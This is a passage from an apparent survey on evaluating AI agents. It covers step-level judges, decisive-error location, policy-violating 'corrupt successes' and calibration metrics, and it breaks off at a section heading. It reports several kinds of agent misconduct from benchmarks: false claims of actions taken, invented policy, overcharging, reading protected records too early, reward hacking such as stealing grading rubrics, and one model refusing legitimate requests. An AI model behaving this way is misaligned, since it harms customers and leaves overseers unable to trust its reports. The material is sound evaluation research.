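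These figures don't show that the precision problem is solved. On the outside firm's set, only about one run in six succeeded, so even an 8% false-pass rate produces many false passes compared with true ones. The published scores imply a precision of about 60% there, lower than the best judge in AgentRewardBench achieved on an easier mix of runs. On the in-house set, precision was close to 100%.

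The human labels are also open to dispute. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's experts had marked as successful and considered 8 of them failures. The outside annotators agreed less about process (κ of 0.36 to 0.45) than about outcome (0.53 to 0.57). OSWorld-Pro's annotators reached 0.85 or more on every question, probably in part because whether a step completes the subgoal is less a matter of opinion than how well the agent worked.

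### Finding the first decisive error

To repair an agent, a developer needs to know where a failed run went wrong. The first step labeled −1 may not explain the failure, because the agent may have repaired that mistake later. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for the decisive error, defined as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

In one example, a team of agents had to count the films that appear in two rankings. The agents retrieved a correct table at step 12, overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing the rankings at step 16, and reported five films instead of six at step 19. The decisive error is the oversight at step 16, which led to the wrong count. DeFA finds such errors by mapping which earlier results each step used, marking suspicious steps, and tracing where each problem came from and what it affected. A judge then chooses the decisive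 error from these candidates.

On Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, DeFA found the exact step in 52.7% of cases with its best model. With the same model, the best of seven other methods reached 43.5%, and a simple prompt to read the run and name the step reached 17.9%. When answers within three steps also count as correct, the gap between DeFA and the simple prompt narrows to 71.7% versus 68.5%. On runs with planted errors, DeFA found the exact step in 80.3% of cases.

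Longer runs by single agents are harder to judge. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people mark the first mistake in runs of up to 200 steps. The best of six judges, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, found it in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. A model with only 4 billion parameters did better after training on the human labels, so part of the difficulty is learning what the annotators count as a mistake. About 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point because the failure built up gradually.

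All these figures measure agreement with somebody's label. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested whether the labels mark causes. They took 47 failed runs by a coding agent, restored the environment at many points in each run, and restarted the agent from there about 330 times per run. If $V(h_t)$ is the agent's chance of success when it continues from the history $h_t$ after step $t$, then the damage done by step $t$ is

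$$\Delta_t=V(h_{t-1})-V(h_t)$$

In one run, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from just before step 6 and in none of 32 restarts from just after it. Step 6 was an ordinary file search that led the agent to focus on the wrong part of the program.

Four judges from OpenAI gave 162 "first mistake" labels for these runs. At 66% of the labelled steps, the measured chance of success didn't drop, and only 7 labels matched the step with the largest drop. Restarting the agent at the point chosen from the measurements would have raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at the step a judge labelled would have lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually over several steps.

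The experiment somewhat understates how good the judges are. $V$ compares each step with the agent's own usual behaviour, so a mistake that the agent makes almost every time causes no drop, even though a developer would want to know about it. The measurements are also noisy: in simulations, the full procedure identified the step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. The study covers only coding tasks and two open models from one family. Still, the restart results count against using such labels to control an agent automatically. For a person debugging a run, a label that is a few steps off is still a useful place to start reading.

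### Steps that look wrong, and judges who know the ending

The two newest judges in that study also found a "first mistake" in 8 of 10 successful runs. Some of those mistakes may have been real, since an agent can make an error and recover. In AgentProcessBench, annotators labelled 4% to 14% of steps in successful runs as incorrect, depending on the source of the task.

Other steps only look wrong. An agent may run a program that crashes and learn from the error message about the missing file it needed to find. A judge might call this step neutral or worse after seeing the run only up to the crash, but useful after reading the rest. Fan and colleagues say neutral steps are so hard to label mainly because their value often depends on what happens later.

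A judge who reads the rest of a run before grading a step may see mistakes in reasonable steps if the run failed, or excuse careless ones if it succeeded. AgentProcessBench tells the judge to avoid hindsight but still provides the whole run, and nobody has measured how well the instruction works. The shop task allows a simple test because runs A and D begin with the same three calls. A judge free of hindsight should give those calls the same labels in both runs.

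Hiding the later steps from the judge would remove the problem, and TRACE does this when it compares a thought only with earlier evidence. But the judge can then assess only whether a step was reasonable, and the evaluator may also want to know whether it helped. It is probably best to ask these two questions separately, hiding the later steps for the first and showing the whole run for the second.

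### What visible reasoning leaves out

Many step-level judges read the agent's written reasoning along with its actions, but that text is an incomplete record of what the model computes. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models can do more and more of their problem-solving without writing it out.

This limits what a judge can conclude when an agent doesn't mention something. Rahman and colleagues' judges found no sign that the agent ever noticed its first mistake in 38.5% of the runs that had one, but the agent may have noticed some of those mistakes without mentioning them. TRACE has the same limitation, because it can't compare an assumption with the evidence bank if the agent never states the assumption.

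Labels based on tool calls and their results are safer. Run D's closing message deserves its −1 regardless of what the agent wrote earlier, because the trajectory contains no call to `return_item`.

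## Correct results reached by breaking the rules

Run C of the shop task books the correct return, so it passes any check of the shop's database. But the agent opened the order without identifying the caller. If the caller was a stranger with someone else's order number, the agent showed them another customer's purchases, and booking the correct return doesn't undo that.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls a trial a corrupt success when it reaches the required end state but the agent breaks a rule or misinforms the user along the way. Advani points out that false successes, such as run D, are a separate group because they fail the benchmark's check, while corrupt successes pass it.

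Corrupt successes take four main forms. Cao and colleagues found all of them in τ-bench airline trials that had received full marks:

- A forbidden action: Mistral-Large-3 quoted a passenger $69 for an upgrade, got a yes, and charged the gift card $209.
- A false statement about policy: Kimi-K2-Thinking told a customer about a 48-hour free cancellation window that the policy doesn't contain.
- A false statement about data: GPT-5 looked up a customer, saw a "regular" membership, and described her as a Gold member when it handed the case to a human colleague.
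- A claimed action that never happened: a customer agreed to a transfer to a human agent, and Mistral-Large-3 never made the call that starts one.

In airline tasks that call for a refusal, an agent can leave the database alone and pass while telling the customer almost anything.

### Comparing what the agent saw, said and did

Cao and colleagues' method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, sorts an agent's actions into reads, writes and messages. It also records the policy, tool results and conversation the agent could see. Four integrity tests then compare these records.

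| Test | What the judge compares | A failure in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The policy and the agent's actions | Opening the order before the identity check (run C) |
| Policy faithfulness | The policy and what the agent says about it | Promising 60 days for returns when the policy allows 30 |
| Data faithfulness | Tool results and the facts the agent states | Quoting a refund of $40 when the order shows $54 |
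| Execution consistency | The agent's claims and its tool calls | Reporting a return without calling `return_item` (run D) |

Grading an agent's actions separately from its statements is useful. An agent that rightly refuses a refund but invents the reason passes the compliance test but fails the policy faithfulness test.

Two further tests concern the customer: whether the agent respected explicit wishes, and whether it answered every direct question or explained why it couldn't. Each test gives 0 or 1. If $U$ is the benchmark's own success score, the gated score is

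$$U' = U \cdot I_{\text{compliance}} \cdot I_{\text{policy}} \cdot I_{\text{data}} \cdot I_{\text{execution}} \cdot I_{\text{wishes}} \cdot I_{\text{questions}}$$

One zero anywhere makes the whole score zero. Runs A and B keep their 1, and run C drops to 0.

### How many τ-bench successes were corrupt

Cao and colleagues ran three models four times on each retail and airline task, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. As the judge, GPT-5 received the policy, the task's reference information and the full transcript, and had to name the turn where each failure occurred.

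| Model and domain | Success | Gated success | Corrupt share of successes | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
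| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

In retail, Mistral has a higher ordinary success rate than Kimi but a lower one once the gate is applied. The gate lowers pass^4 more steeply than the success rate because one breach in four trials makes the whole set fail. If breaches had been spread randomly across GPT-5's retail successes, its pass^4 would have fallen to about 0.17. It fell only to 0.24, so the breaches were somewhat concentrated in certain tasks.

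The researchers read all 131 airline trials that the judge had called corrupt and agreed with 124 of the verdicts (95%). In a separate random sample of 150 reported errors, they confirmed 89%. In a third, automatic check, the agent had made a call missing from the reference in about 90% of the cases where the judge reported an unnecessary or forbidden call. This is weak evidence, since a call can be missing from the reference and still be allowed.

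All three checks start from errors that the judge reported, so they don't measure how many breaches it missed. This matters most for GPT-5, which judged its own trials. The errors it reported held up about equally well for all three models, so there is no sign that it treated the other two unfairly. But it may have overlooked faults in its own transcripts that it would have noticed in theirs, in which case its 27% is too low. Only a review of the trials it passed as judge could reveal this. The swap between Kimi and Mistral is less likely to be affected, because GPT-5 was judging neither itself nor a closely related model.

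Some of the corrupt successes were due to faults in the benchmark. In one trial, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change a basic economy ticket, then offered a new booking for $186. The simulated customer accepted but put the stop marker in the same message, so the trial ended before GPT-5 could make the booking. The judge recorded an unkept promise. If GPT-5 had made the booking, which the policy allowed, the benchmark would have failed it for changing the database. The trial also contained a genuine breach, because GPT-5 had earlier started a transfer that the customer had explicitly refused. Stop markers also explain 4 of Mistral's 14 airline cases of this form.

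### Grave and trivial breaches

Cao and colleagues concede that their gate ignores how serious a violation is. In one trial, Kimi told a customer that basic economy tickets can't be modified, without mentioning that cabin upgrades are an exception. That trial scores zero, as does the one with the $209 charge.

A count of breaches can be a poor measure of harm. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) introduces AgentPex, which uses a language model to extract explicit rules from an agent's instructions and check each trial against them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks in 58 of the paper's τ²-bench trials but broke at least one rule in 48 of those (83%). Its most common breach by far was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. o4-mini never did that, but seven times it changed accounts without verifying the customer, which neither Claude nor GPT-4.1 did.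 Those seven cases matter more to a shop than hundreds of messages sent alongside a tool call.

An agent can break even an authentication rule without doing harm. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) audited 1,368 τ²-bench retail trials by Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 17 trials the agent looked up products before authenticating the customer, and 13 of these trials still got full marks because the scoring doesn't check the order. The lookups were of the product catalogue, which reveals nothing about any customer. The same policy allows only one tool call at a time, and agents broke that rule in about a fifth of the retail turns in which they called tools.

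Breaches are much rarer when programs check a short list of explicit prohibitions. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) reports 2,640 trials on tasks with at least one forbidden action, forbidden argument or protected record. Agents respected all the prohibitions in 91.2% of these trials and passed every check in 66.8%. Even if every trial with a breach had otherwise succeeded, corrupt successes would make up at most 12% of all successes. The models and tasks differ from Cao and colleagues', and so does the scope, because these checks don't cover what the agent says. In the airline trials, false statements about policy or data made up 35% of GPT-5's errors, 55% of Mistral's and 65% of Kimi's.

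### Evidence the agent was not allowed to use

Some rules concern what an agent may know. Suppose someone asks whether Morgan, an employee, could have known on March 5 that a customer was likely to leave. The agent finds a March 12 report that the customer was likely to leave and answers yes. This may match the answer key, but it relies on a report that didn't exist on March 5. Flynt calls such answers "state-invalid correct".

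Flynt's GroundEval program looks for correct results reached by breaking the rules without using an LLM judge, and it always gives the same trajectory the same score. Every document in the test has a date and belongs to a system, such as email or meeting transcripts, and every role can open only certain systems. The program checks each document fetched in the recorded tool calls against the role's permissions and the cut-off date. If the agent claims that one event caused another, the program checks whether the agent retrieved both events and whether the log links them, for example through a shared ticket number.

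In one test, an agent had to decide whether Patty, who works in human resources, could have known about a design discussion. The discussion was recorded in a meeting transcript that her role couldn't open. The agent opened four transcripts, saw that Patty had attended one of the meetings, and concluded that she had access. GroundEval counted seven violations in the run.

Flynt tested one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 96 questions about a simulated company. On the 30 questions about what somebody could have known, the violation rate was 12.4%, and the penalty for violations lowered the combined score from 0.47 to 0.36. The other 66 questions produced no access violations. Flynt doesn't report how often a correct answer rests on forbidden evidence. The agent's answer was wrong in all three worked examples, so an answer key alone would also have marked them wrong.

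The comparison with LLM judges is also unfair. Two judges gave scores of 0.90 and 0.85 to the answer that said a page didn't exist, though the agent had never opened that page. The judges saw only the question and the answer, so they couldn't have known what the agent opened.

*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested 11 recent models for the fault in run C, opening a protected record too early. Each of its 100 tasks comes in two versions, and in 98 of them the versions look identical to the agent at the start. The company's records show that the request is authorised in one version and not in the other. To pass, an agent must do the work in the authorised version and avoid every forbidden read or action in the other. A program checks both from the logs.

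Pairing the two versions catches agents that skip verification even when the skipped check does no harm in one of them. If the customer in run C really owns the order, the agent has opened nothing it shouldn't have, and DeputyBench wouldn't count the unverified read in that version as harm. But an agent with a habit of skipping verification would also open the order in the version where the caller is an impostor, and would fail the pair.

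Of all the violations in the unauthorised versions, 78.3% were premature reads and only 9.3% were wrong decisions made after the agent had seen enough evidence. The share of premature reads depends on the mix of tasks, 42 of which restrict what the agent may read. Gemini 4 Neon never carried out a forbidden action, but it read protected records too early in about a third of the unauthorised versions. It passed 59.3% of the pairs, and would have passed 92.7% if premature reads didn't count as failures. GPT 6.2 Astra passed 59.8% and would have passed only 64.8% under the same change, mainly because it refused nearly a third of the legitimate requests. The gap between the two models is therefore half a point if premature reads count as failures and about 28 points if they don't.

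### Passing the test without doing the task

In run C the customer at least gets a real refund. An agent with direct access to the shop's database could instead write the row that the grader checks for without triggering any payment, which researchers call reward hacking. Evaluators usually find reward hacking by reading trajectories, because the end state looks right.

How evaluators count cheating can decide the result. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same software. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working hours, that it can complete in about half of its attempts. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more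 than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the nonprofit research institute MIRI, collects other rates of reward hacking from 2026. Cursor, which makes coding software, used a model to review 731 trajectories by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful solutions as retrieved from a known solution rather than worked out. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of a test called MirrorCode, for example by trying to steal the grading rubric.

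The MirrorCode percentage counts attempts, whether or not they worked, while the Cursor percentage counts only successes. Some of the behaviour Cursor counted would be acceptable outside a test. A programmer who finds a published fix has done the job, although finding it is little evidence that they could have written it.

*BaitBench* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges found reward hacking in the submitted solution in 57.1% of their verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate (76.1%) and Kimi K2.5 the lowest (20.8%). A prompt about validity lowered the rates by only 6 points. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), by contrast, found that agents rarely hacked when the instructions explicitly prohibited it. The wording may explain the difference, or BaitBench's shortcuts may have been more tempting. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested agents on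 games with verifiable exploits. Telling the agents to obey the rules reduced hacking but didn't end it, and most models hacked more often as the games got harder.

Hacks are hard to find in long runs. *Aligning Autoresearch* assembled 169 research trajectories that contain hacks, most of which the researchers inserted. The median trajectory has 264 commands and over a million characters, and typically only one command is a hack.

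### Gates and weighted sums

An evaluator who has found a breach still has to decide what it does to the score. A gate multiplies success by compliance, as in the "completion under policy" measure that *SkillHarness* (2026) uses for agents that operate computers. With $C_i$ for completion of task $i$ and $P_i$ for compliance, each 0 or 1,

$$\text{CUP}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i P_i$$

A weighted sum adds the parts instead, so good marks on one test can make up for a failure on another. We can compare the two methods in the shop by adding a run G, which does everything right except that it tells the customer the refund takes three days when the tool result gives five. The first column of scores gives equal weight to success and Cao and colleagues' six tests.

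| Run | Weighted average | Gate on all six tests | Gate on the identity rule only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| C (no identity check) | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| D (no return, false claim) | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| G (wrong refund date) | 0.86 | 0 | 1 |

C and G get the same high score under the weighted average, and both get zero under the full gate. Only the narrow gate gives them different scores, and the evaluator can still report G's mistake as a separate count.

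AgentPex uses a compromise. It takes a weighted average of its scores $S_i$ but caps the result at the lowest score among a set $K$ of critical checks:

$$S=\min\left(\min_{c\in K}S_c,\ \frac{\sum_i w_iS_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right)$$

Capping the score when a critical check fails works only if the right checks are in $K$, the set of critical checks. AgentPex always treats its check of the agent's messages as critical, but puts rules about the order of actions, such as verifying identity before changing an account, one tier lower. In one trial the agent correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings, but AgentPex capped its score at 85 out of 100 for four subjective or overly polite remarks. If an agent skipped verifying identity, that would lower the average but wouldn't cap the score, unless a critical check also caught it.

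Sharma and colleagues note that weighted sums can also count one mistake twice when two tests overlap. Gates avoid this, but the judge's errors add up across tests. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 2% of clean runs on each of six tests, independently. A clean run passes all six tests 89% of the time, and four clean runs all pass only 62% of the time. A gated pass^4 is therefore hard to interpret unless the tests are very accurate.

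A rule deserves a gate if breaking it does harm that a correct result can't repair. Examples are rules against opening a stranger's order or charging customers more than they agreed to. Zhao and Lin make this argument for confidential records. They call penalising premature reads a normative choice, and defend it because nobody can undo a read. A rule against chatty messages doesn't need a gate, nor does a limit of one tool call at a time, unless the software depends on it. Evaluators can count breaches of these rules and report them next to the success rate.

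The check behind a gate should be reliable, so it should usually be a program rather than a judge. The agent must also be able to finish the task without breaking the rule. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents under strict security policies, tests this by replaying each task's reference solution under the strictest policy. If the solution no longer passes, the researchers try to write one that complies. Without this step, a gate could fail every agent on a task that the policy made impossible.

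Finally, the evaluator has to decide whether a failed attempt to break a rule counts. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026) counts only violations that took effect, not requests that the system refused. That is sensible for measuring damage, but a developer who wants to know what the agent would do with weaker safeguards should also count the refused attempts.

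## How calibration is measured for one answer and for a whole run

The graders described so far can show that run D of the shop task never booked the return, but only if somebody applies them. A shop that handles thousands of requests can't have its staff review every run, so it has to choose which ones to check. Suppose a check costs $3 of staff time and always catches a failure, while an unnoticed failure costs $20. Checking saves money on average when the probability of failure is above 3/20, or 15%. The agent's closing message doesn't help the shop choose, because it is the same in all four runs. If the agent also stated its probability of success, the shop could check every run below 85%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how users can use an agent's confidence to decide whether to act on its work, verify it or defer.

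The probability helps only if it is accurate. Suppose an agent gives a 0.9 probability of success on six tasks and succeeds on three, and gives 0.6 on four tasks and succeeds on one. The shop would leave the first six unchecked and lose $60 on the three failures, although checking all six would have cost $18.

### Calibration and discrimination

Let $c$ be the stated confidence and $Y$ the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent is calibrated if $\Pr(Y=1 \mid c=p)=p$ for every value $p$ it states. Discrimination is its ability to state higher confidence for successes than for failures. An agent can have either without the other. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that always states its average success rate is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence doesn't show which tasks it will fail. An agent that states 0.02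 before every success and 0.01 before every failure discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated.

A reliability diagram shows calibration. The evaluator sorts the tasks into bins by stated confidence and plots each bin's success rate against its average confidence. A calibrated agent's points lie on the diagonal. The example gives two points, (0.9, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.25), both below the diagonal, so the agent is overconfident.

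The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of tasks in each bin. With $N$ tasks in bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$, and $\bar{y}_m$ and $\bar{c}_m$ for the success rate and average confidence in bin $m$,

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\bar{y}_m-\bar{c}_m\right|$$

In the example this is $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.35 = 0.38$.

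The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. If the evaluator groups tasks by the exact number stated, with $n_k$ tasks at confidence $c_k$ and an overall success rate $\bar{y}$, the score splits into three parts:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-Y_i)^2=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(c_k-\bar{y}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{y}_k-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

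Reliability is the penalty for poor calibration, and resolution is the credit for separating tasks with different success rates. Uncertainty depends only on how often the agent succeeds. The example gives $0.145-0.015+0.240=0.370$, so nearly all of the avoidable error comes from poor calibration.

The log score is the average of $-\ln c$ for successes and $-\ln(1-c)$ for failures. It penalizes confident mistakes more severely than the Brier score does, and a single failure at a stated confidence of 1 makes it infinite.

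AUROC measures discrimination. It is the share of all success-failure pairs in which the success has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. The example has $4 \times 6 = 24$ pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 9 of them and ties in 12, so AUROC is $(9+6)/24=0.625$. Ties matter because agents tend to state round numbers. The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print gives no credit for ties. Under that formula, this agent would score 0.375, apparently worse than guessing, and an agent that always states the same confidence would score 0.

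| What the agent states | ECE | Brier | Log score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on six tasks, 0.6 on four | 0.38 | 0.370 | 1.05 | 0.625 |
| 0.4 on all ten | 0 | 0.240 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 on the six, 0.25 on the four | 0 | 0.225 | 0.64 | 0.625 |

The last row shows recalibration, which replaces each stated number with the success rate observed at that number. It removes the reliability penalty but leaves AUROC unchanged, because the order of the tasks is the same. (These corrections come from the same ten tasks that they are scored on, which flatters them. A real evaluation would fit them on other tasks.)

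An accuracy–coverage curve shows how accurate the work is when a user keeps only the tasks the agent was most confident about. Coverage is the share of tasks kept. In the example, keeping the six most confident tasks gives 60% coverage and 50% accuracy, and keeping all ten gives 40% accuracy. Many papers plot the error rate instead and call the result a risk–coverage curve.

Brier scores are hard to compare between agents with different success rates. Rabanser and colleagues use 1 minus the Brier score as their overall measure of predictability and describe their metrics as independent of accuracy. But an agent that succeeds 95% of the time and always states 0.95 scores about 0.95 on this measure, while one that succeeds half the time and always states 0.5 scores 0.75, even though neither agent's stated confidence separates its successes from its failures. Dividing the Brier score by the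 uncertainty term and subtracting the result from 1 corrects for the difference in success rates. A constant forecast at the success rate then scores 0, the overconfident agent in the table scores −0.54, and its recalibrated version scores 0.06.

### Scores that reward honest reports

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what it believes. The Brier score has this property. If the true probability of success is $p$ and the agent states $c$, the expected score is

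$$\mathbb{E}\left[(c-Y)^2\right]=p(1-p)+(c-p)^2$$

The agent can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when $c=p$. An agent with a 70% chance of success has an expected score of 0.21 if it states 0.7, 0.25 if it states 0.9 and 0.30 if it states 1. The log score is also proper. The average absolute difference $|c-Y|$ is improper because the same agent's expected score would be 0.42 for an honest 0.7 but 0.30, which is lower and so better, for claiming certainty.

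ECE is not a proper score either. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. If the evaluator doesn't group the stated probabilities, each occurs only once, and the success rate at each is either 0 or 1. A forecaster that states the true probabilities therefore gets an ECE of at least 1/3. A forecaster that always states 0.5 gets an ECE close to zero on a large sample, even though it ignores the differences between tasks.

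Binning reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. With $n$ tasks spread over $m$ bins, an honest forecaster's ECE from chance alone is on the order of $\sqrt{m/n}$, according to *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025). A constant forecast puts every task in one bin, so this error is only on the order of $\sqrt{1/n}$.

A forecaster that learns each outcome before making the next forecast can also use later tasks to improve its record. Suppose an agent states 0.5 on ten tasks and succeeds on four, then states 0.5 on two tasks that it is certain to complete. Its record at 0.5 is now six successes in twelve, so its ECE is 0. Honest forecasts of 1 on the last two tasks would have left an ECE of 0.08. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) found that every calibration measure then in use was far from truthful when forecasts come in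 sequence. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that no measure can be perfectly truthful in that setting and still meet the basic requirements of a calibration measure.

When all the forecasts come before the outcomes, perfect truthfulness is possible. Hartline and colleagues split the forecasts into two bins at a random boundary $q$ between 0 and 1 and average over all boundaries:

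$$\text{ATB}=\mathbb{E}_q\left[\frac{1}{N^2}\left(\Big(\sum_{i:\,c_i<q}(c_i-Y_i)\Big)^2+\Big(\sum_{i:\,c_i\geq q}(c_i-Y_i)\Big)^2\right)\right]$$

The overconfident agent in the table gets 0.124. An agent that always states 0.4 still gets 0, because the measure only tests calibration. The Brier score is truthful, but it doesn't approach zero for a calibrated agent, so a score of 0.24 doesn't by itself show whether the agent is calibrated. An evaluator therefore needs a proper score, a calibration measure and a ranking measure together.

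### ECE on small samples

An agent that states 0.8 confidence and succeeds 80% of the time has only about a 30% chance of succeeding on exactly eight of ten tasks. Expected calibration error (ECE) counts a deviation in either direction as an error, so this perfectly calibrated agent would get an average ECE of about 0.10 on ten tasks and 0.03 on a hundred. If a calibrated agent instead spread a hundred tasks evenly over ten confidence bins, its average ECE would again be about 0.10.

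*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) points out that this overestimate can differ in size between models, so it doesn't cancel out when an evaluator compares two. The paper subtracts an estimate of the bias, which helps most with many bins or few samples. In simulations, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that bins with equal numbers of tasks give less bias than bins of equal width. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that an evaluator who treats any sizeable ECE as proof of miscalibration will reject well-calibrated models too often.

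Using fewer bins causes a different error. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time when it states 0.72 and 60% when it states 0.78, the two mistakes can cancel out in a bin from 0.7 to 0.8. No choice of bins solves this in general. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee a consistent estimate of the squared version of ECE from a finite sample. Agents that state only a few round numbers avoid much of this problem, because each number can have its own bin.

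Lin and colleagues suggest simulating a perfectly calibrated agent many times, with the same number of tasks and the same bins, and comparing the real agent's calibration error with the simulated ones. If the real error falls within the simulated range, it could be due to chance.

### What the number refers to in a run

In a run, a stated 0.9 might refer to the next tool call or to the finished task. Write $h_t$ for everything the agent has seen and done up to step $t$, and $Y_t$ for whether step $t$ was right. A step's confidence estimates the probability that $Y_t=1$. The run's confidence estimates

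$$\Pr(Y=1\mid h_t)$$

where $Y$ is now the success of the whole task. In run D the agent could have stated 0.95 for each of its three calls with good reason, because all three were correct. The run failed because of a call that the agent never made, and no step had a confidence score for that.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trains agents to estimate, at every step, the probability that the whole task will succeed. It uses final success because long tasks have many valid paths, so it may be unclear whether a single step was correct, while the outcome is clear. A developer who wants to know whether a particular call is safe still needs a probability for that call.

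The evaluator also has to decide when to ask:

- **Before the run**, the agent knows only the request. Its estimate can help decide whether to give it the task at all.
- **During the run**, an estimate after each step can trigger a check or a handover while there is still time to act.
- **After the run**, the agent or another program can use the complete record, as *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) does for coding agents. This estimate suits a shop that is choosing which finished runs to review.

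The number can come from the agent's own words, or a program can compute it from the probabilities the model assigned to its output or from the model's internal activations. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses the output probabilities from the whole run, while earlier methods used only those from the final action.

Measuring calibration also requires a rule for missing confidence scores. Hathidara asks the agent for a whole number from 0 to 100 and records 0.5 if it gives no readable number. In one test on a simulated web shop, the untrained model gave a readable number in only 8% of samples, so its AUROC of 0.50 mostly reflects the default value.

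### Combining the confidence of several steps

If an agent states its confidence at each step, the evaluator can combine the numbers into one for the run. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, compare the last value, the mean and the minimum, and use a product in their mathematical account. Here are the results for four steps with confidences of 0.9, 0.95, 0.6 and 0.9, next to the figures that Zhang and colleagues measured for a standard agent on 140 tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator:

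| Rule | Example | ECE in ALFWorld | AUROC in ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.306 | 0.913 |
| Mean | 0.84 | 0.286 | 0.783 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.255 | 0.667 |
| Product | 0.46 | – | – |

Confidence at the last step ranked runs best but was the worst calibrated, while the minimum across steps was the best calibrated but ranked runs worst. The last step may rank runs best partly because an agent still searching at the 50-step limit has failed and probably states low confidence. The mean can hide one step with very low confidence among many routine ones. The minimum reflects that step, but it tends to fall as runs get longer because each extra step is another chance of a low number.

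The product has a clear meaning under two conditions. One failed step must ruin the run, and each number must be the chance that the step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. Ordinary step confidences don't guarantee the second condition, even if they are perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues show this with a coin. Suppose an agent has two steps, and both succeed if the same coin lands heads. Stating 0.5 for each is calibrated and the product is 0.25, but the run succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the product is still 0.25 and the run never succeeds. In general, for two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$,

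$$\Pr(\text{both succeed})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In real runs, steps tend to succeed or fail together. In an ALFWorld experiment, Lin and colleagues counted a step as correct if it didn't take the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would get that far without a wrong step, but 62% did. Overconfidence can matter much more than this dependence. For chains of four unrelated questions, multiplying the stated confidences gave an ECE of 0.36 to 0.53, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers.

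The condition that one failure ruins the run often doesn't hold either. In the experiment with unchecked plans described earlier, nearly three quarters of the runs with a failed call still succeeded.

Another option is to score the complete response once instead of combining steps. Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025), in *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, tested both approaches, flagging a response if any single step looked bad. On conversations with an average of 13.5 questions, a trained scorer reached an AUROC of 0.95 step by step and 0.69 on the whole. On school mathematics, GPT-4.1-mini did better when it scored the whole solution (0.88 against 0.67). The conversations favour the stepwise method because one wrong answer makes the whole response count as wrong. (Mavi and colleagues' scores are probabilities of error, so flagging the worst step requires their maximum, although the formula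 in the paper takes the minimum.)

### When easy tasks and late steps look like foresight

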